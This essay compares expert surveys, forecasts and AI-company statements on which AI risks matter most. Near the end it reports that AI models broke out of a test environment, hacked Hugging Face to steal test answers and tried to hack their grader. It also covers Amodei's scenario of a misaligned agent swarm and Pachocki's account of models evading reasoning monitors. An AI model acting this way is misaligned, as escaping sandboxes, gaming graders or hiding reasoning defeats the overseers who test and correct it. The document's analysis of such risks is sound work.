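The risks most likely to end in catastrophe therefore form a different list from the one the researchers put first. Axios wrote in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) that the five risks stood out for their higher probabilities. That is wrong for false information, which has a lower probability than misalignment and governance failure (14%).

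### How the list changes if companies and governments act

With pragmatic mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The panel therefore saw environmental harm and inequality and unemployment as among the hardest risks to reduce, though neither was among the five most severe.

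Competitive dynamics, by contrast, fell from 16.6% to 7%. This is surprising, because a company that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit, and such problems are notoriously hard to solve. The scenario may explain much of the drop. It assumes that companies and governments make an effort, but a race matters largely because it discourages that effort. Saeri and colleagues add that the highest-rated risks had the most room to fall, so a large drop doesn't show that a risk is easy to reduce.

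The most quotable result is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson compares this with nuclear power and aviation, where he says people would treat such odds as intolerable. But the paper describes 10% as a convenient reference level and notes that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks above or below that level.

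The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined into one, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off others. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each probability were exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but the experts never estimated a total, and MIT Sloan warns against calculating one.

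The experts agreed more readily about who should act. They assigned high responsibility for nearly all the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and ranked information, finance and national security among the most exposed sectors.

### What worried the whole panel

When Saeri and colleagues asked about top concerns, everyone could choose up to three of the 24 risks, with or without expertise in them.

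| Risk | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% of the panel. The leading risk was picked about twice as often as that, but almost three-quarters of the panel left it out. Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as dispersed rather than showing consensus.

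Competitive dynamics, one of the most severe risks by average score, is missing from this list, as is accidental false information. The list instead includes two other information harms, deliberate disinformation and the "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised falsehoods leave people without a shared set of facts. If these two had been a single category, between 22% and 44% of the panel would have chosen it, depending on how many people chose both, so it might well have come first. More people chose the leading category because it is broad, covering malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. In the UCL survey, too, the order of worries depended on how finely the researchers divided them.

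Misalignment was a top-three concern for 18% of the panel, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. This figure may be unreliable, because the trade publication wrongly puts fraud and scams at the top of the same list. If it is right, misalignment ranked below the top concerns but got considerably more votes than it would have by chance.

### What forecasters expect

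In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chances of specific events instead of rating categories. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 35% for the public.

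The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the AI experts. Specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do, but an event of this size is hardly extreme, since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Both groups estimated that such an event, if it happens at all, has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

The causes forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, then transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Mistakes are much more prominent here than in the MIT panel's list, and the low threshold probably explains some of the difference. A faulty AI system that shuts down a hospital's power could kill 50 people, but it is harder to see how it would kill a million. Cyberattacks,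 however, are at or near the top in both studies.

The MIT team also combined cyberattacks and weapons in one category, whereas LEAP's results list cyberattacks, military systems and deliberate weaponization separately. In LEAP's results, cyberattacks lead and weaponization is in the second tier. We can't tell from the MIT figures whether its specialists would also have ranked cyberattacks above weaponization.

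LEAP also included a question about a far larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered it for two possible worlds. In the slow-progress world, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress world, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
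| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are far below those of the MIT panel, partly because the threshold is about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the group's estimates as a roughly fivefold increase in risk if AI progresses faster. This fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

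Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a disaster that could kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into protective measures first.

The institute also collected estimates for a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert estimated a 15% chance by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. These estimates compare AI with dangers such as natural pandemics, but they don't show which kind of AI risk the experts fear most. Forecasters disagreed partly about what to count as caused by AI. Those who gave it a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that it is hard to imagine one without it.

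Other questions in the same wave concerned harms well short of mass death. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. The experts expected annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Ranking these outcomes by probability would put growing cybercrime first and the death of a tenth of humanity last, while ranking them by the number of lives at stake would nearly reverse the order.

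### Automated AI research

The MIT list had no separate category for AI systems that do AI research, though it included "AI development" under dangerous capabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this danger in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

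The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make other AI dangers worse. One participant said it "just speeds up other threat models". An AI that is better at research could produce systems that are better at hacking, persuasion or weapons design, so someone who fears any of these has a reason to fear automated research too. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six mentioned the concentration of power, because the first company or country to automate its research might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns.

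Participants could call the risk urgent without expecting runaway progress. In sixteen interviews, they expressed doubts about explosive growth, often because of limits on computing power or data. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers. But only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, by doing more and more of the work of building its successors.

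"Twenty of 25 leading researchers" is a weaker result than it sounds. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops, one of which was about self-improving AI, and ten through personal networks and recommendations. The team also looked for critics and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but people who have written about self-improving AI are still more likely than others to find it important.

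The interview format also made this result more likely. Participants discussed automated research at length before the interviewer asked how it compared with other AI risks, and they had no list of alternatives to rank. Claude, an AI model, then sorted their positions into the categories in the paper's charts. The interviews show clearly why a researcher might put automated research first, but they don't measure how many researchers in the wider field would do so, and Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

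### Do specialists put their own field first?

The interviews suggest that experts may generally rank the risks they study highest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their severity ratings, since people rated only risks in their own areas and may be especially worried about those.

The MIT panel allows a rough test of whether experts simply vote for their own field. Its most common specialisms were the lack of transparency in AI systems, which 60% of members claimed, and governance failure, which 57% claimed. If members had voted that way, both should have ranked very high among their top concerns, but neither was in the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, although only 31% of members claimed expertise in them, and power centralization, in which 29% claimed expertise, came second.

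The test is rough because the average member claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, so most members could choose all three of their top concerns from their own fields. A better test would compare how often cyberattack specialists and other members chose cyberattacks.

The suspicion fits some risks better than others. Overreliance on AI ranked much higher among the whole panel's concerns than in the severity ratings by people who know the subject, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the suspicion were right. Environmental harm fits better. Only 34 members claimed expertise in it, the fewest for any risk, and they gave it a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, according to PPC Land. Yet it was not among the panel's top five concerns. The specialists may know something their colleagues don't, or they may be unusually worried. With so few of them, a few high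 estimates could also have raised the average.

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a risk that ranks high even among people who don't specialize in it. The MIT panel as a whole chose their category more often than any other. LEAP's participants, who include superforecasters picked for their accuracy rather than for knowledge of hacking, named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster. Automated AI research has no comparable support from outside its field, but neither the MIT panel nor the participants in LEAP's ninth wave could choose it separately, so its absence from their lists doesn't show that other experts consider it unimportant.

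## Why the ranking changes with the question

Experts rank false information, malicious use, dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks highest, depending on the survey. This is partly because each survey reached different people. But the same group with the same beliefs can also produce different rankings, depending on what a survey team asks and how it sorts the answers.

### One hundred researchers and four rankings

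Suppose 100 researchers are assessing three dangers from AI. All of them see a 95% chance that misinformation does as much harm as 100,000 deaths, and a 10% chance that a major cyberattack kills 500,000 people. Extinction would kill 8 billion, but the researchers disagree about how likely it is. They also disagree about how much concern each danger deserves over the next thirty years, the period covered by AI Impacts' concern ratings.

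| Researchers | Chance of extinction | Concern about misinformation | Concern about a cyberattack | Concern about extinction | Greatest worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1% | Substantial | Extreme | None | Cyberattack |
| 46 | 5% | Extreme | A little | Substantial | Misinformation |
| 4 | 20% | Substantial | Substantial | Extreme | Extinction |

Four ways of ranking the dangers give these results:

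| Measure | Misinformation | Cyberattack | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who name it as their greatest worry | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| People who rate it a substantial or extreme concern | 100 | 54 | 50 |
| Average estimate of its probability | 95% | 10% | 3.15% |
| Expected deaths (probability times toll) | 95,000 | 50,000 | 252 million |

Researchers most often name cyberattacks as their greatest worry, but misinformation ranks first by concern and by probability. Extinction ranks last on all three measures, yet its expected toll is more than 2,500 times that of misinformation. A campaigner could truthfully say that half of these researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction, and a sceptic that only 4% name it as their greatest worry and 96% think misinformation deserves more concern.

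The 46 researchers who see a 5% chance of extinction but worry more about misinformation may have sound reasons. They may expect extinction to come late, if it comes at all. The AI Impacts concern question covered the thirty years to 2053, while most respondents estimated the chance of extinction with no deadline. Respondents gave only even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, so much of the danger they saw may lie after 2053. The 46 may also think they can do more about misinformation, or they may reject setting priorities by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous toll.

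Even for the 50 sceptics, a 0.1% chance of extinction implies 8 million expected deaths, over eighty times the figure for misinformation. Misinformation would rank first only if they put the chance of extinction below about 1 in 84,000. The ranking by expected harm therefore depends on whether people who call extinction very unlikely mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and few people have had any reason to work that out.

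The UCL respondents' answers about training data show a similar gap. O'Donovan and colleagues asked them whether companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images. Only a quarter said yes, and more than 65% wanted some constraint, such as permission from the creator or a way to opt out. Yet training data came up in 1.1% of the answers about people's greatest worry. The 3.4% who named existential risk could likewise be a small part of a much larger group who take it seriously.

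### Splitting and merging categories

A worry also ranks lower when a survey team divides it among several categories. The table regroups 22 of the UCL team's 51 codes by the cause of the harm.

| Cause | UCL codes | Largest code | Sum of codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Malicious use, misuse, misinformation, manipulation, fraud | 10.6% | 32.1% |
| Structural risk | Impact on jobs, power concentration, inequality, profit-driven, tech companies, speed, geopolitics | 7.1% | 21.9% |
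| Mistakes and careless use | Performance, black box, overuse, uncritical use, human in the loop | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| Misalignment and very powerful AI | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 4.0% | 12.0% |

The sums are upper bounds, because one answer could receive up to three codes. An answer about criminals who sway elections with deepfakes might count under malicious use, misinformation and manipulation. The true share for each cause lies between the share for its largest code and the sum. In the one case we can check, it is close to the sum. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of these codes. The overlap could be larger elsewhere, for instance between existential risk and alignment.

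Merging codes makes the fear of very powerful AI look much more common. Existential risk came sixteenth on its own, but the five codes in the bottom row could together cover up to 12.0% of answers. This merged group would rank first, ahead of malicious use at 10.6%, if all the other codes stayed separate, but it drops to last once we merge those by cause as well.

Some codes fit their row only loosely. The code "misuse" also covers careless use, but its sample answer is about AI "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. "Misinformation" includes any false content that AI spreads, intended or not. Without these two codes, the misuse row would fall from 32.1% to 13.4%. The structural row could also include general societal impacts, regulation, deskilling, energy use and environmental harm, which would raise it to 36.1%, above misuse.

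The bottom row has the same problem. Only "alignment and control", at 4.0%, is clearly about misalignment. A respondent who feared extinction might have been thinking of an engineered virus, which would be misuse. "Disempowerment" here means the loss of human agency or meaning through automation, which could happen without any system pursuing the wrong goal. The sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which may not express a fear.

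We therefore can't tell from the UCL answers whether misuse or structural risk worries researchers most. They do show that very powerful AI was not the greatest worry of most respondents. The "only 3%" figure is correct for one code, but on the most generous count 12% of answers expressed a related fear.

### Thresholds and dates

The MIT panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 1% or less. The two groups were estimating very different events, so the gap doesn't mean the MIT panel was at least twenty times as worried.

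| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT panel | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08–1% |
| LEAP experts | The same | 2050 | 1–5% |
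| LEAP experts | The same | 2100 | 2–10% |
| AI Impacts respondents | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |

The lower figure in each LEAP range assumes slow AI progress and the higher one assumes rapid progress.

In the LEAP results, the same experts give very different estimates depending on the threshold for disaster. Their estimate for 2050 is 62% when the threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but between 1% and 5% when it is the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The date also matters, since the estimate for the larger disaster rises tenfold between 2030 and 2100 if progress is rapid.

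The two panels' estimates are also closer when we limit the LEAP forecast to 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the LEAP experts gave the smaller event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, if it happens at all. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which falls within the MIT panel's range of 13% to 22% for its five most severe risks. This calculation is rough because multiplying the medians of two separate questions doesn't give an exact result.

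The MIT panel still seems more worried. Fifty deaths are much easier to reach than a million, and the LEAP question covered every kind of AI harm, while the MIT experts rated one category at a time. Both differences are reasons to expect a higher figure from LEAP rather than a similar one. However, the MIT scale also counted harms that the LEAP question left out, such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since 3% and 20% would count as consistent.

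Some of the remaining difference may arise because Saeri and colleagues published means, while the LEAP figures are medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was more than three times the median.

The word "extinction" causes a similar problem. Most people who cite the AI Impacts figure of 5% leave out the second half of the question, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace (2025) admits in *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the survey she leads, that it is unclear how much of the 5% was for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked only about extinction by 2100, where the median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

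### The dispute over the AI Impacts questions

Some researchers think that asking for a probability of extinction pushes people towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

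This is a fair criticism of the general question about the long-run effects of such machines. It applies less to the three direct questions about extinction, which referred only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". Their medians were 5% or 10%, no lower than the 5% on the general question. The assumption may still have influenced those answers, because respondents saw the general question first and could have kept it in mind.

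Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism or what the AI could do. One of the three direct questions did include a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and it drew the highest estimates, so more detail might have made the results more alarming. But van Erven's point still holds, because respondents with no mechanism in mind can only base their estimates on a feeling.

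O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL write that asking experts for predictions "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers". That seems too harsh, because Grace and colleagues published the full spread of answers, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A reader who sees only the median misses this uncertainty. The UCL team's stronger criticism is that a question about the probability of extinction gives no way to express the views of someone who thinks about AI's dangers in other terms.

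Grace's main defence is that the answers are useful even if they are poor forecasts. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to a common claim that would reassure the public if it were true. She adds that governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, so it is better to collect the guesses of many informed people than to rely on the unstated guesses of a few. She also writes that the numbers should prompt more careful analysis and that nobody should act on the exact figures. Dietterich similarly called for funding to assess each risk and benefit carefully.

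On steering, Grace points out that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Those respondents were chosen at random, and the team has published its data, so critics could compare the two halves to see whether the order changed the estimates. Her team also tested questions by having people think aloud as they answered. This can reveal confusing questions, but not necessarily ones that make a remote possibility feel more likely.

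The most worrying evidence comes from another survey, in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in 2023 about existential risk from AI in two ways. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. If an AI researcher's estimate of 5% fell by the same factor, it would become about 1 in 20 million. The expected toll would fall from 400 million deaths to about 400, and extinction would drop from first to last in the ranking by expected harm.

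Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their answers this much. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but wants to enter a whole number would pick 0 or 1, not 5. She knows of only one study that found the effect. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had more time to notice such an error, yet they gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good reasons to think the typical respondent did not mean one in a million. But Grace also says that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. We can therefore learn little from the survey about how unlikely the sceptics think extinction is, and their ranking of risks by expected harm depends on that probability.

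Critics also point to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. This answers the charge that funders paid for a particular result. A team that cares about extinction is still more likely to ask about it, but that affects which subjects the survey covers more than how people answer.

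### What a blank box leaves out

The UCL team's open question avoided suggesting answers, but it favoured whatever came to mind first. A researcher who has just read about deepfakes may write "deepfakes", even if a list would have reminded her of something she considers worse. The same respondents gave quite different answers when the team showed them a list. They put cybercrime third among AI's possible harms, but fraud made up only 0.9% of the written answers and security 1.2%. Some answers about cybercrime may have been coded as malicious use, though that category covers many other things.

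Open answers also leave some of the judgment to the person who sorts them. Many of the UCL answers were too short to sort with confidence. "No" went into the category for answers that did not address the question, while "Nothing, it's just a software" counted as having no worry. The paper gives no measure of how often two people sorting the same answers would have agreed. About 13% of respondents in the final dataset left the box empty, and they may have had no worries, had several, or lacked the time to answer.

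O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also had an outlook of their own. They present the low share for existential risk as a corrective to what they see as an excessive focus on speculative dangers. Neither their view nor Grace's interest in extinction makes the results wrong, but each team chose a format that suited its concerns. Asking for a single answer in a blank box tends to produce a low number for extinction, while asking for a probability tends to produce a number that sounds high for something so terrible.

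### Who chooses to answer

Each survey's results leave out most of the people invited to take it. Grace compares her 15% response rate favourably with that of the UCL survey, whose team analysed answers from 4% of the researchers invited. She cites a 2003 review of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but the review suggested that the rate would be about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

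A low response rate can bias a survey if people with certain opinions answer more often. Grace's best evidence that her vague invitation and payments prevented this comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about a subject they had barely considered, and their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

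Critics of the questions could still have skipped the survey, as Dietterich did. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people opened it and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome no chance, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the share giving it at least 10% would fall from 38% to 32%. Even this extreme assumption would leave many worried researchers, but it would push the median just below 5%. The claim that a majority gives at least a 5% chance is therefore less secure than the claim that a large minority does.

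Nobody can set useful limits of this kind for the people who never opened the survey. If they would all have answered below 5%, only about 8% of the people the team reached would have answered 5% or higher. There is no reason to expect them all to agree, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

Grace's team therefore looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The women who answered expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but women made up only about a tenth of either group. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America. Correcting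 for the lower response rate in Asia would make the results slightly more alarming.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she rarely answers requests from strangers. She suggested to Scientific American that busy senior people would be missing. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average invited researcher, but those who did gave much the same estimates as everyone else. Mitchell also objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't test that objection, because the team never invited people who publish only at those conferences.

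O'Donovan and colleagues offer no similar comparison for the UCL survey, so we know less about who is missing from it. But even a twofold response bias in each survey would not explain the gap between them. If researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk were half as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be just under 7% instead of 3.4%. If researchers who see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome were twice as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey, their true share would be 41% instead of 58%. These corrected figures are still far apart, as we would expect if most of the gap comes from the questions.

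## What AI companies and their staff say they fear

Statements and essays published by people at AI companies show which dangers they raise unprompted, whereas survey respondents answer questions the organisers chose. But they write for a purpose, such as gathering signatures, planning research or persuading a government, and the purpose affects which dangers they mention.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, which was written to gather signatures. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but it named no cause, so people with different fears could sign. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* contrasts it with a letter from earlier that year that asked for a pause in AI development. Top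 researchers supported the pause letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so. The extinction statement called for no restrictions. The company leaders' signatures therefore show that they took extinction seriously, but not which cause they feared most or what they would give up to prevent it.

### The dangers that companies plan for

Companies' research plans are more specific about causes. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. They leave out mistakes because they expect them to cause severe harm much less often. They also leave out structural risks, even though they call them "a much bigger category", because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create alone. Anyone who reads the paper's focus as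 a ranking of dangers will therefore place structural risk too low.

Shah and colleagues also limit the paper to harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, though they note that other risks are important too. They postpone addressing the new risks that superintelligence might bring, and plan for systems about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks. But in 2025 they already thought it plausible that automated research would start a runaway feedback loop, which became the main fear in the company statements of 2026.

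Safety frameworks are stronger evidence of a company's priorities than research papers, because they commit the company to act. Each framework lists model abilities that oblige the company to add safeguards or hold the model back. The table compares the versions that the three companies published in 2025, though they revise these documents often.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Main cause |
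| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Monitored, no formal threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Misuse |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | None | None (removed in April) | Threshold (added in September) | Misuse |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Could worsen any risk |
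| AI that undermines human control | Part of the safeguards for automated research | Under study | Exploratory threshold | Misalignment |

All three companies had thresholds for weapons and for automated research. The weapons threshold matches a risk the MIT panel ranked near the top. But false information, which AI researchers rated as deserving the most concern, barely appears, and unemployment, inequality and competition between companies don't appear at all.

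The companies may still consider those harms important. Their frameworks rely on testing models, so they list severe dangers that developers can measure in a model and do something about. Under DeepMind's framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, staff check whether a model can cause severe harm and add safeguards only if it can. They can test whether a model helps a novice to make a toxin, but no test of a single model would detect an arms race.

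Sorting AI dangers by ability also hides their cause. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that several outside safety experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI has promised to stop development at that level until its safeguards improve, but it had not confirmed that the incident qualified. People usually discuss hacking as an ability that a criminal might misuse, but the cause here was misalignment, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

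### The statements of 2026

A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and many signers' comments. It is almost the reverse of the 2023 statement, because the signers describe how things could go wrong but not how badly. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

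The signers describe competitive pressure more clearly than any other cause. It discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, so all of them may go faster than any of them would like. The signers' worry about control implies misalignment, but they don't use that word, or the words "extinction", "misuse" or "unemployment". Nolan reports that a central concern was the combination of self-improving AI and misalignment. That is probably true of many signers, but David Krueger, whom she quotes in support, runs a nonprofit and does not work for one of the companies.

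Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" lets readers think of today's hacking incidents while signers think of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was right, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

The signers' comments support him. Three signers from OpenAI all wanted the option to slow down, but they would use it very differently. Leo Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Micah Carroll named both misuse and misalignment and thought the world might one day want an indefinite ban. The third, who goes by viemccoy, opposes stopping and looks forward to a future with many superintelligences.

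Mowshowitz also reproduces a count of signatures by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

About 4% of the three companies' staff had signed at that point, and half of these signers worked for Anthropic. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree, since many may never have considered signing. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent people. Many prominent people did sign, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement is good evidence that people at the top of competing companies fear runaway progress, but weak evidence of what a typical employee fears.

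#### Amodei and Pachocki

Two of those prominent signers published their own essays in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among AI's risks, and adds that a commercial race to the bottom can make them worse (Amodei, 2026). But only two things, neither of them misuse or unemployment, convinced him that companies must now slow down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which he describes as the work of a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

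Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That much damage would be a catastrophe on the MIT panel's scale even if nobody died. This is much more specific than a general warning about extinction, and by late 2027 anyone will be able to check whether such an attack has happened. If it has not, the forecast could still have been reasonable, because he wrote only that a swarm could be capable of it.

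He also says a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from the extra time. Now, he argues, they could use another year or two to study how models go wrong. His view of what to do may therefore have changed more than his view of the danger.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts misalignment at the centre more clearly than Amodei does. He calls alignment the core problem in AI research. Developers train a model to behave well in certain situations, but a more capable model will meet situations increasingly unlike those, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how it will behave in them.

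OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this text, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

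Pachocki also mentions cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and extreme concentration of power. He expects misuse and misalignment to become harder to tell apart, since an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator wanted. He gives no probability of disaster and does not mention extinction, although he hopes to leave the future "in humanity's hands". Pachocki, who helps decide what OpenAI does, doubts that researchers should greatly accelerate AI research. Yet OpenAI directs its own research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which is the competitive pressure described in the July statement.

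#### Twenty-two authors on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this fear. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less.

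The central idea is a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research produce better AI systems, which can then do more research, faster. But discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these effects as a number, r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

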